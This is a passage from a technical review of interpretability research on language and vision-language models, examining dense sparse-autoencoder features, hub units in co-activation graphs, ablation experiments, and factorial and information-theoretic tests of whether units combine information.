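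Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training procedure. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. The dense features therefore depend on a particular part of the residual stream.

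This alone does not rule out the artefact explanation, because removing the directions with the most variance would also prevent an autoencoder from relearning them. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found that only one pair of features mostly reconstructed the first principal component, while the others had little in common with even the top five components.

Dense features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If a list of hubs includes both features in a pair, it counts one signal twice.

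Some dense features track the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text. Others relate to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. Removing one entropy-related direction changed the entropy far more than removing randomly chosen directions. The change was much smaller when the researchers held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed, so this direction affects entropy largely by rescaling the rest of the vector.

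A position feature could easily become a hub, because the activations of many units drift in the same direction over a text. Such a feature carries information, but it doesn't have to combine several sources if it only counts tokens since the last full stop. An entropy feature may need to reflect many aspects of the context, because a model's uncertainty can have many causes. The ablation shows how the direction affects the output, but not what determines the direction's value.

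The best candidates for integration are dense features in the middle layers that seem to follow the current topic. One pair of these features switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one feature of a pair and asked a second language model which of the two the continuation resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the second model rated 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when it was given examples of the features from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The meaning of these features therefore seems to depend on the text, although steering does not show which earlier tokens determine it.

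Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

### Checking hubs against known outliers

An outlier coordinate need not be a hub, since correlation does not depend on scale. Massive activations correlate strongly with one another, but Macocco and colleagues report four or fewer of them in most models. To become a hub, a coordinate that spikes on one token must also correlate with many ordinary coordinates. In a text of 256 tokens with a correlation cutoff of 0.3, each of those ordinary coordinates must be about five standard deviations from its usual value on the token with the spike. A coordinate that is large on most tokens could instead gain links if its variations followed the overall size of each token's vector.

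Whether outliers are hubs has to be measured, so studies of hubs should report how many of their hubs are known outliers and how much overlap to expect by chance. In a layer of 5,120 coordinates, the top one per cent by degree and the top one per cent by size are 51 units each. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about half a unit on average, so even five shared units would be a strong sign of a connection.

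The main analysis by Zheng and colleagues does not include this figure for Qwen2.5. They cite Timkey and van Schijndel, as well as Dettmers and colleagues, but as examples of sparsity in neural networks. Zeroing hubs and zeroing the most strongly active units did different amounts of damage, so the two sets cannot be identical, though they could share many members.

Ranking units by average size can also miss massive activations. If a coordinate reaches 1,000 on one token in 1,024 and is otherwise near 1, its average size is only about 2. A list of outliers should therefore include both the coordinates with the largest single values and those that are large on most tokens. Researchers who recompute a graph without its extreme tokens should drop the first token and any delimiters where activations spike.

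Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) included a control for outliers in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Selections from two separate halves of the data overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent. They then repeated the procedure with grammatical sentences only, half of them falsely labelled ungrammatical. If the method simply favoured units with extreme activations, the overlap should have stayed high, but it fell to about 1 per cent.

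The grammar study compares a unit's activations under two conditions, so a unit that is equally extreme under both gains no advantage. Hub studies cannot use this control directly, because they rank units by degree, the number of co-activation links, which involves no such comparison. An outlier unit with many links would therefore still rank high.

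## What happens when hubs and co-active groups are removed

Removing hubs harms language models far more than removing equally many random units, so the models depend on at least some of their hubs. But in the main test on language models, accuracy probably fell to the level of guessing, which makes it hard to tell what the hubs contribute. Researchers have also removed groups of units that are active or influential together. Several of these groups matter for predictions, but removing one that had seemed statistically well supported lowered the model's loss.

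### Zeroing hubs in language models

Zheng and colleagues set one per cent of the coordinates in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models to zero for every token, then tested the models on the MMLU exam questions. Removing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, while removing those with the highest activation or the highest degree lowered it by at least 20 per cent. Removing the highest-degree coordinates lowered accuracy the most in all five models.

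The paper does not specify whether its percentages are shares of the original accuracy or percentage points. The difference matters because MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. For each reading, the table shows the original accuracy each model would have had if removing its hubs left it at exactly 25 per cent.

| Model | Reported drop | Starting accuracy if the drop is a share | Starting accuracy if the drop is in points |
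|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% | 95% |

Another experiment in the same paper helps show whether the 57.5 per cent drop in the 1.5B model's accuracy is a share of its original accuracy or a number of percentage points. Removing the quarter of the model's coordinates with the lowest degree reduced accuracy by 11.73 per cent, to just over 51 per cent. If the reported drops are shares, the model started at about 58 per cent, and losing 57.5 per cent of that leaves about 25 per cent, which is chance. If they are percentage points, it started at about 63 per cent, and losing 57.5 points leaves about 5 per cent. The first reading is more likely, although a model could score 5 per cent if it often failed to name any of the options.

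The other four models fit the same pattern, since the starting accuracies in the third column are plausible and rise with model size. If every model fell to 25 per cent, the relative drop is 1 − 25/A, where A is the starting accuracy in per cent. Larger models would then show larger drops only because they started with higher accuracy, and the drops would not be evidence that larger models rely more on their hubs.

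A score at chance also doesn't show how a model failed. The model may have lost the knowledge being tested, the ability to match an answer to its letter, or the ability to process text at all. Perplexity on ordinary text, which Zheng and colleagues already compute for their probes, would be a better measure because it can keep rising long after exam accuracy has fallen to chance.

The comparison between degree and activation is more informative, provided that the model stays above chance when the most active coordinates are removed. For the 14B model, the paper reports a "relative performance drop" of over 95.5 per cent compared with removing the most active coordinates. If this means that the performance loss was 95.5 per cent larger, removing the most active coordinates reduced performance by about 36 per cent and left the model at around 53 per cent. In that case, the coordinates chosen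 by degree were more important than those chosen by activation. Some of the high-degree coordinates could still be outliers that a ranking by average activation misses.

Removing units with few links does much less damage. In the 1.5B model, zeroing the 10 per cent of coordinates with the lowest degree reduced accuracy by 2.86 per cent, and the models stayed above chance until about half of their low-degree coordinates were removed. Zheng and colleagues propose removing low-degree coordinates to make models smaller. With 25 per cent removed, the 1.5B model had over 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 30 per cent under WANDA, an established pruning method.

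However, they do not compare removing low-degree coordinates with removing a random 10 or 25 per cent. In the first experiment, removing a random 1 per cent of coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. If that loss grew in proportion, removing a random 10 per cent could lower accuracy by up to 10 per cent, so it is unclear whether low-degree coordinates are safer to remove than typical ones.

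The same researchers also looked for single coordinates with a specialised effect. They set a coordinate to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and counted how many answers changed. Coordinate 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 3.57 times as much effect on questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as on social science questions. A search through hundreds of coordinates will turn up some lopsided effects by chance, so the ratio would need to be confirmed on questions not used in the search. The paper does not identify this coordinate as a hub.

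### Altering hubs in vision-language models

He and colleagues ran a similar test on two of their vision-language models. For each image-question pair, they zeroed the top one per cent of units by degree (the hubs), the top one per cent by activation, or a random one per cent. Zeroing the hubs caused the largest drop in performance on both data sets. Zheng and colleagues found the same order when LLaVA-1.5-7B had to count the objects in an image.

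Removing hubs caused the largest drop around layer 11 in InternVL3-1B but at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. He and colleagues warn against assuming that these layers are where the model combines image and text. Damage at layer 0 reaches every later layer, so a large effect there may mean only that the rest of the model received faulty input.

He and colleagues also scaled one hub in layer 11 of InternVL3-1B and the five layer-0 hubs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B up and down, leaving the other units unchanged. Even small changes noticeably reduced accuracy at naming colours and counting objects, and increases did about as much harm as decreases. They conclude that these hubs work properly only within a narrow range.

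Some symmetry is to be expected of any unit that matters. Multiplying a unit's activation by s has roughly the same effect as multiplying all the later weights that read it by s. Training adjusts those weights until small changes in either direction no longer improve predictions. Near s = 1, the loss is therefore approximately

L(s) ≈ L(1) + ½c(s − 1)²

where c measures how sensitive the model is to that unit. An increase of 10 per cent and a decrease of 10 per cent both add 0.005c to the loss. What could set hubs apart is a larger c, and showing this would require scaling ordinary units by the same factors. If one of the altered hubs is an outlier coordinate, changing it would also rescale all the others through normalisation.

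In a third experiment, He and colleagues tested whether a strong link matters in its own right. They replaced the activation of one unit in each model's most strongly linked pair with its partner's activation, a random vector, or the negative of its partner's activation. Using the partner's activation did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. The random vector caused a moderate drop in performance and the negative caused the largest, especially in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model depends on how the two units vary together.

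The same order would appear if the damage depended only on how far the replacement moved the unit from its original value. Suppose both units have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The mean squared change is 2(1 − ρ) for the partner's activation, 2 for an unrelated signal of the same variance, and 2(1 + ρ) for the partner's negative. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.2, 2 and 3.8. The partner's activation is then close to the unit's original value, so using it as the replacement should do little harm even if no later layer compares the two units.

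A better test would replace the unit's activation with a copy of itself plus fresh noise, adjusted to correlate at 0.9 with the original. This also gives a mean squared change of 0.2 but uses no information from the partner. If this replacement did as little harm as substituting the partner's activation, the experiment would give no reason to think the link matters.

### Choosing the comparison units and the replacement value

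The hub tests compare removing hubs with removing the same number of random units, but hubs may differ from random units in ways other than degree that affect the damage. A unit with a large variance usually affects later layers more, whatever its degree. To isolate the effect of degree, a researcher would pair each hub with a unit from the same layer that has a similar mean and variance but few links.

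For units that are usually zero, such as sparse-autoencoder features, the two units in each pair should also fire at similar rates. Zeroing a feature that fires on half of 10,000 tokens affects the model's computation on 5,000 of them, while zeroing one that fires on two per cent affects it on 200. Even if both features matter equally when they fire, removing the first will do about 25 times as much total damage.

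The replacement value also affects which units seem important. If a unit has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean squared change from replacing its activation is as follows.

| Replacement | Mean squared change | Unit with μ = 50, σ = 1 | Unit with μ = 0, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | 2,501 | 25 |
| The unit's average | σ² | 1 | 25 |
| Its value on another, unrelated input | 2σ² | 2 | 50 |

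Zeroing disturbs the first unit a hundred times as much as the second, while substituting the average disturbs the second 25 times as much as the first. A hub that is almost constant could therefore look essential under zeroing but irrelevant when its value is replaced with its average or with its value from another input. The last method, called resampled ablation, has the advantage of giving later layers a value of a familiar size.

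When several hubs are replaced at once, it also matters whether the replacement values come from the same input. Taking them all from one input preserves the correlations between the hubs, while taking each from a different input produces combinations that the model may never have encountered. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the damage comes from these unusual combinations.

Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues both use zero as the replacement value in their main removals, so the size of the damage may depend heavily on that value.

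### Damage to other tasks

If removing some units harms one task, it may harm every other task just as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this for circuits in five language models. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part of the model influenced the answer and selected the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

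One set of experiments treated attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts of a circuit, and another used single MLP neurons. To test whether a circuit mattered, it was zeroed and the loss of accuracy was compared with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. Zeroing most circuits reduced accuracy more than zeroing their controls. Repeating the experiments with averages in place of zeros led to the same conclusions.

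Matching controls by type is sensible because removing an entire MLP usually has a larger effect than removing one attention head. But there may be too few components of the same type left to compare against. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and only 26 MLPs. With one of the two scoring methods, circuits in the Gemma 2 models were at least 93.5 per cent MLPs. A 20-member circuit of this kind would contain about 19 MLPs, leaving only 7 for the control. Hub studies could have the same problem when the hubs include the units with the largest activations in a layer, because no other units are comparable.

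To measure whether a circuit is specific to its task, Li and Subramani removed it and recorded how much accuracy on the task fell. They then subtracted the average fall caused by removing the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with the other. Removing the addition circuit, for example, would typically lower accuracy on addition only slightly more than removing the circuit for a science quiz.

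The circuits were this unspecific because they shared many parts. With the first scoring method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so a circuit's membership depended more on the method than on the task.

Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, in that removing one harmed its own task far more than other tasks, but they were inconsistent across examples. In the median case, only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for an example belonged to the task's shared circuit, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and MLPs.

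In the Boolean logic experiments, mostly the same heads and MLPs appeared in the circuits for different examples, yet removing them did little more damage than removing the control set. Parts can therefore recur across inputs without being especially important, so finding the same hubs across texts does not show that a language model depends on them.

To test whether hubs are specific to a subject, one could build separate graphs for law and mathematics questions, remove the hubs of each, and measure accuracy on both subjects. The average graphs for these subjects are very similar, so they would probably share most hubs, and removing those hubs would probably lower accuracy on both. That result would be equally consistent with a hub that combines information for every task and with a coordinate that keeps the rest of the vector at the right scale.

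### Removing groups of co-active attention heads

Units that are active together might also work together. Xu tested this for attention heads with a procedure called closure. It starts from the Ising model described earlier, which measures how strongly heads tend to be focused on the same inputs. An algorithm divides the heads into strongly coupled groups, and the experimenter zeroes all the heads in one group at once.

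Xu then measured the change in accuracy, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token) and the target logit (the correct token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). Five random sets, each with as many heads as the group, served as controls. A group passes if removing it worsens all three measures and at least one of the changes is clearly outside the range of the controls.

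Xu picked one group of heads per test, favouring groups with few couplings to other heads and groups whose members attend to the same kind of position, such as the previous token. The tests therefore cover the most promising groups rather than typical ones. Two of the three models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. The third, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 separate MLPs, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

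| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural text used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
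| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

All four groups in the dense models passed, although Xu calls the result for 25 heads in Pythia weak. The artificial sequences provide limited evidence about how the models do the task, because they could hardly do it even before heads were removed. OLMo predicted the right token in 20 of 2,000 cases before the removal and in 5 after it. Its loss before the removal was 9.47, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens.

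Five controls are also very few, since a randomly chosen group would be the most damaging of the six sets one time in six. The natural-text result for OLMo is much more convincing, because removing the chosen group cut accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent, while removing any of the random sets slightly reduced the loss.

Even there, the heads' position in the model may explain part of the difference. The ten heads are all in the first two layers, and Xu describes the controls only as random sets of ten. If those sets were drawn from the whole model, each would contain about one head from the first two layers on average. Early heads affect everything after them, so the controls should come from the same layers, as they did for the artificial sequences.

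The natural-text result for Pythia raises the question of compensation. Removing nine heads lowered the target logit by 3.0 but increased the loss by just 0.05. Xu concludes that later layers partly reconstructed what the heads had contributed. A simpler explanation follows from the definition of the loss:

loss = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(target)

where zⱼ is the logit of token j. Before the removal, the average loss was 5.96 and the average target logit was 12.19, so the first term averaged 18.15. Afterwards it averaged 6.01 + 9.19 = 15.20. It fell by 2.95, which means that the scores of competing tokens fell almost as much as the score of the correct one.

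Subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A lower target logit therefore doesn't by itself show damage, and the small change in loss can be explained without any repair by later layers. The heads still matter, because accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent, which a uniform shift cannot cause. Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure for such tests, but its lead over the logit of the best competing token would be a safer measure.

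An experimenter can test for compensation directly by removing a group and measuring the damage under two conditions, first letting the later units respond freely, then holding them at the values they had before the removal. If the damage is greater when the later units are held fixed, they were compensating for the removed group.

### A cluster that failed the test

In OLMoE, the groups found on natural text matched the heads' known attention patterns no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.006. The router sends different texts to different experts, so Xu divided the examples into four sets by routing and fitted an Ising model to each.

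The index rose to 0.191 in one set of 637 examples. To check whether any division into four would produce an index this high, Xu divided the examples at random ten times. The highest index in each division averaged 0.085 (standard deviation 0.035), so 0.191 was 3.05 standard deviations above the random average.

Removing a group of 22 heads from this set nevertheless lowered the loss, and lowered it more on the other examples than on those used to find the group. The 3.05 standard deviations measure how well a whole clustering matched the known attention patterns, not how well this group did, and only two of the 22 heads had a pattern clear enough to classify. The result still shows that a clustering can pass a careful statistical test while one of its most isolated groups has no useful role in the predictions tested.

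Xu suggests that the heads mostly add noise. Another possibility is that the model was too confident in its wrong answers and removing the heads reduced that confidence, which would lower the loss without improving accuracy. On the examples used to find the group, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points and the target logit fell by 1.52. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points on the other examples. The drop in the target logit counts as damage under the study's criteria, although Xu treats it as part of the failure.

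Two further results suggest caution about inferring function from activity. The same dense model produced quite different groups on artificial and natural text, with an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.15 between the two groupings. Xu also tested heads at earlier stages of training. In OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy even before they had begun to do so. In an early Pythia checkpoint, some heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no damage.

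Passing the closure test also does not show that the heads in a group work together. If one of five heads produced the whole effect and the other four merely responded to the same signal, removing all five would do just as much damage as if they worked together. To find out, researchers have to remove the heads separately and in combination.

### Testing members of a group separately

Shilov and colleagues did this for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but they linked neurons that often influenced the same predictions rather than neurons that were often active together. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the token's log probability changes with that activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and linked pairs that were kept for the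 same prompt much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

They then tested each group on new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after an intervention. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of token x before and after. It is 0 if nothing changes. A group is necessary if removing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when the group is kept and nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers are zeroed. A third test checks that those layers matter, since otherwise any group in them would count as sufficient.

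The six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel after "an" clearly passed the test. Removing them gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept these six neurons and four others that are influential on many prompts, and zeroed all the other MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues zeroed the other neurons in those layers, again except the four, and tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts. The table gives the mean divergence for some of these combinations, with each neuron named by its layer.

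| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The six neurons in the group can largely substitute for one another. The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone, but removing only this neuron or only the one in layer 5 adds at most 0.01 to the divergence. Removing both adds 0.59.

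In this pattern, removing two units together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, because each can replace the other. This is easy to mistake for integration, where the units combine different information. But if each unit supplied an essential part of a computation, removing one would do about as much damage as removing both. Substitutes also complicate the hub tests, because if the hubs are near-copies of one another, removing fifty of them may amount to removing a single signal.

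Other groups depend heavily on single members. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron might combine the other neurons' outputs, or it might do most of the copying itself. Keeping it while removing the other six would help distinguish these possibilities, but finding out how a unit combines several inputs also requires changing those inputs.

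Overall, the groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The tests cover only the last token of each prompt, so they miss any group whose members work at different positions. They also leave attention and the MLPs in all other layers intact, so a sufficient group does not produce the prediction alone.

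A smaller run with one million prompts is the most relevant to co-activation. Groups built from the usual influence score explained 9.94 per cent of prompts. When Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by activation alone, without the gradient, the groups explained only 2.5 to 2.8 per cent. The original groups explained 2.9 per cent when their members were shuffled, with each group's size and layers kept the same. At least with this selection method, high activation together was a poor guide to which neurons jointly support a prediction. A graph based on correlations might do better, but it would have to pass the same tests.

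Shilov and colleagues did not test removing the neurons most similar to hubs. Seventeen neurons were among the most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. The researchers excluded them from the groups and kept them active in every test, including the four in the vowel example. Small groups can thus account for some of what a layer does while these neurons are active, but it is unknown how well the groups would do without them.

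## Testing whether a hub combines information

Zeroing a hub can do the same damage whether the hub supplies a constant, passes on a signal from one source, or combines signals from several. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the hub's sources as well as the hub itself, and check whether the effect of one source depends on the others.

### Incoming and outgoing influence

Activation patching can measure a hub's incoming and outgoing influence. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the colour of an object in an image. To measure incoming influence, the experimenter copies a source unit's activation from one run into the other and records how much the hub's activation changes. To measure outgoing influence, the experimenter copies the hub's own activation and records how much the output changes. In the earlier ten-unit example,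 patching would show no influence in either direction between the follower and its nine neighbours.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) combine both sides into one number, a unit's contribution to the output. In the image classifier ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. A very active channel can also lower the score of the predicted class, which its activation alone would not reveal.

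The main method divides the predicted class's score among the units so that their contributions add up to the score. These contributions don't show whether units work jointly. For example, if the output is A × B and both units rise together from 0 to 1, each is assigned half the score. Each is also assigned half if the output is A/2 + B/2, where the units contribute separately.

A source may also reach the output by several routes. Path patching lets a change travel along one route while holding the units on other routes at their original values. Suppose source A raises the output by 10 in total, but by only 4 when its effect can pass only through the hub. If the effects of the routes add, the other 6 bypasses the hub. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method on image classifiers. It zeroes some channels in one layer and restores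 every channel outside the circuit in the next layer, so the effect can spread only through the circuit.

Single interventions can miss a unit's influence when the model has a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies GPT-2 small on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 logits above the other. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name into the answer, yet removing all three lowers this margin by only 0.28 because backup heads take over. The drops from removing each head separately add up to 0.30, so the three look minor and independent. The dependence appears only when the experimenter removes the backup heads too.

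The Jacobian measure uses derivatives in place of interventions. *A Path Already Walked* defines the effective connectivity from component A to component B as

EC(A→B) = average over inputs of ‖J(x)‖²

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of B's activations with respect to A's on input x, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Computing derivatives in batches can be much cheaper than patching every pair, but a derivative describes only very small changes. If a hub computes ReLU(x − 5) and x is 2, the derivative is zero, although patching x to 9 would raise the hub from 0 to 4.

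Squaring the derivative also hides joint dependence. Suppose the hub equals A × B, and B is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. The derivative with respect to A is 1 or −1, so its square is always 1. A hub that copied A would get the same score. Recording how the derivative varies with B would be more informative, because A and B interact if B changes A's effect.

The gated MLPs that produce activation spikes can multiply in this way. Each neuron computes φ(g) × u, where φ is the gate function and g and u are weighted sums of the input, so changing g changes how strongly the neuron responds to u.

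### Joint dependence on two sources

A factorial test measures joint dependence directly. The experimenter switches sources A and B on and off in all four combinations and records the output Y each time. The interaction is

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

where the first subscript is 1 if A is on and the second is 1 if B is on. Suppose the output is 0 with neither source, 2 with A, 3 with B and 5 with both. The interaction is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0, as it would be for a relay that adds its inputs. If the output with both sources is 9, the interaction is 4, so the pair has an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects.

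The table lists five possible hubs. If the whole output passes through the hub, zeroing any one of them while both sources are on would lower the output by 9.

| What the hub supplies | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Source A alone | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The sum of A and B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| More than the sum | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
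| The same signal from either source | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −9 |

The adding hub does bring two sources together in a weak sense, but each has the same effect whatever the other does.

In a real network, the interaction could arise somewhere other than the hub. To check, the experimenter freezes the hub at one value and repeats all four conditions. If the interaction falls from 4 to 0.5, the hub carries most of it. Freezing similar units that are not hubs shows whether the fall is unusual. Trying several frozen values also helps, because a hub that controls other routes may open them at one value and close them at another.

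A large fall in the interaction when the hub is frozen doesn't by itself show that the hub combines A and B, so the experimenter also has to check that each source changes the hub's own activation. Suppose the output is B × H, where the hub's activation H depends only on A. Freezing the hub removes the interaction, even though the hub receives nothing from B. An outlier coordinate could behave like this if it varied with A and rescaled B's contribution through normalisation.

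The choice of output scale can also create an interaction. If four logits are −4, −2, −1 and 1, their interaction is zero. The logistic function converts them into probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73, and the interaction becomes 0.36. Researchers should choose the scale before running the test. Logits are usually the better choice because converting them into probabilities can make additive sources appear to interact.

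The test needs more data than a simple removal test, because errors in all four averages affect the result. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.5, the interaction has a standard error of 1.

In the vision-language models that He and colleagues studied, the two sources could be the image and the question. Suppose one image shows a red ball and a blue cube, another shows a blue ball and a red cube, and the question asks for the colour of either the ball or the cube. Neither the image nor the question alone determines whether the answer is "red" or "blue". If the output is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", and the model always favours the correct answer by 3 logits, the four outputs are 3, −3, −3 and 3, and the interaction is 3 − (−3) − (−3) + 3 = 12. Freezing the hubs one at a time would show which ones the interaction depends on.

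### Interpreting paired removals

Removing two sources together is closely related to the factorial test. Starting with both sources on, removing A costs Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, removing B costs Y₁₁ − Y₁₀, and removing both costs Y₁₁ − Y₀₀. Therefore

interaction = (loss without A) + (loss without B) − (loss without both)

In the example with outputs 0, 2, 3 and 9, removing one source lowers the output by 6 or 7, depending on the source, and removing both lowers it by 9, so the interaction is 6 + 7 − 9 = 4. The interaction is positive when the sources have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they can substitute for each other, like the vowel neurons in the previous section.

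*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections into three kinds of gate by how inputs combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums them. The method compares the effect of corrupting a connection in an intact run with that of restoring it in a corrupted run. Corrupting one input is enough to break an AND gate, but restoring one is not enough to repair it. The reverse holds for an OR gate. Using only one of these tests can therefore miss connections that matter.

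As a check, the study compared removing one connection into a unit with removing two. For AND gates, removing two changed the model's predictions about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information-theoretic measures of combination require only recordings. Two units are redundant if they give the same information about a target, and synergistic if the pair gives information that neither gives alone. For example, suppose a target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone gives no information about the target, but together they give one bit.

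Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, applied related measures to channels in three types of image classifier. They built two graphs for each layer. The redundancy graph gives channels i and j a link of strength

Rᵢⱼ = −½ ln(1 − ρᵢⱼ²)

where ρ is their Pearson correlation. The synergy graph uses the extra information that a pair gives about the target T, compared with the better channel alone:

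Sᵢⱼ = I(T; Yᵢ, Yⱼ) − max{I(T; Yᵢ), I(T; Yⱼ)}

Here T is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones.

The redundancy graph is a co-activation graph, since R depends only on the size of the correlation. A hub in it is a channel that shares a lot of its variation with many others, so other channels may be able to replace it. The removal results weakly support this. Safaai and colleagues compared pairs of channels that captured similar amounts of variation from their inputs, and in 55.3 per cent of pairs, removing the channel with stronger links to its peers did less damage.

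This does not contradict the heavy damage from removing hubs in language models, because removing many coordinates at once can also remove their substitutes.

When Safaai and colleagues kept only the strongest 10% of links, the redundancy graph divided into clearer communities than the synergy graph at every depth. So communities in a co-activation graph may not show which channels are informative together.

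Safaai and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of peers that could predict each channel almost as well as all its peers could. In layers near the input, 28 to 48 per cent of channels needed just one peer, and they call these channels near-duplicates. The criterion compares that one peer's prediction with the prediction from all the peers, so a near-duplicate can still differ greatly from its peer. For example, if all the peers together explained 20 per cent of a channel's variance and one explained 19.5 per cent, that one would be enough. In the deepest layers, 67 to 78 per cent of channels reached the study's limit of ten peers.

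To test whether other channels could replace a given channel, Safaai and colleagues sampled 2,720 channels and rebuilt each from a linear combination of eight peers. Among channels whose removal clearly raised the loss, the replacement reduced the damage in 84.3 per cent of cases, with a median recovery of 68.7 per cent. How well the peers predicted a channel was a better guide to recovery than how much information the channel carried about the task.

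A replaceable channel can still combine information, since its peers may combine it in the same way. The replacement experiment therefore measures how much the network needs a particular channel when the others are present, but does not determine what that channel computes.

A more serious limit is that the synergy measure S, which uses linear correlations, can be positive when two units' effects simply add and zero when they multiply. Suppose T is the sum of Y₁, Y₂ and some noise, all independent with variance 1. Each unit alone gives 0.20 nats of information about T (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and both together give 0.55, so S is 0.35. If T is instead the product of Y₁ and Y₂, and both average zero, S is zero. The factorial test would show the opposite in each case.

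Safaai and colleagues describe their measures as proxies. They repeated part of the analysis with estimators that do not assume normally distributed activations, and the broad pattern held. But the estimates for individual channels agreed only weakly across estimators, so they are a poor basis for calling a particular hub synergistic.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) analysed how information flows over time between pairs of attention heads in language models. It ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. For one mixture-of-experts model, the study ranked experts instead and found a similar pattern.

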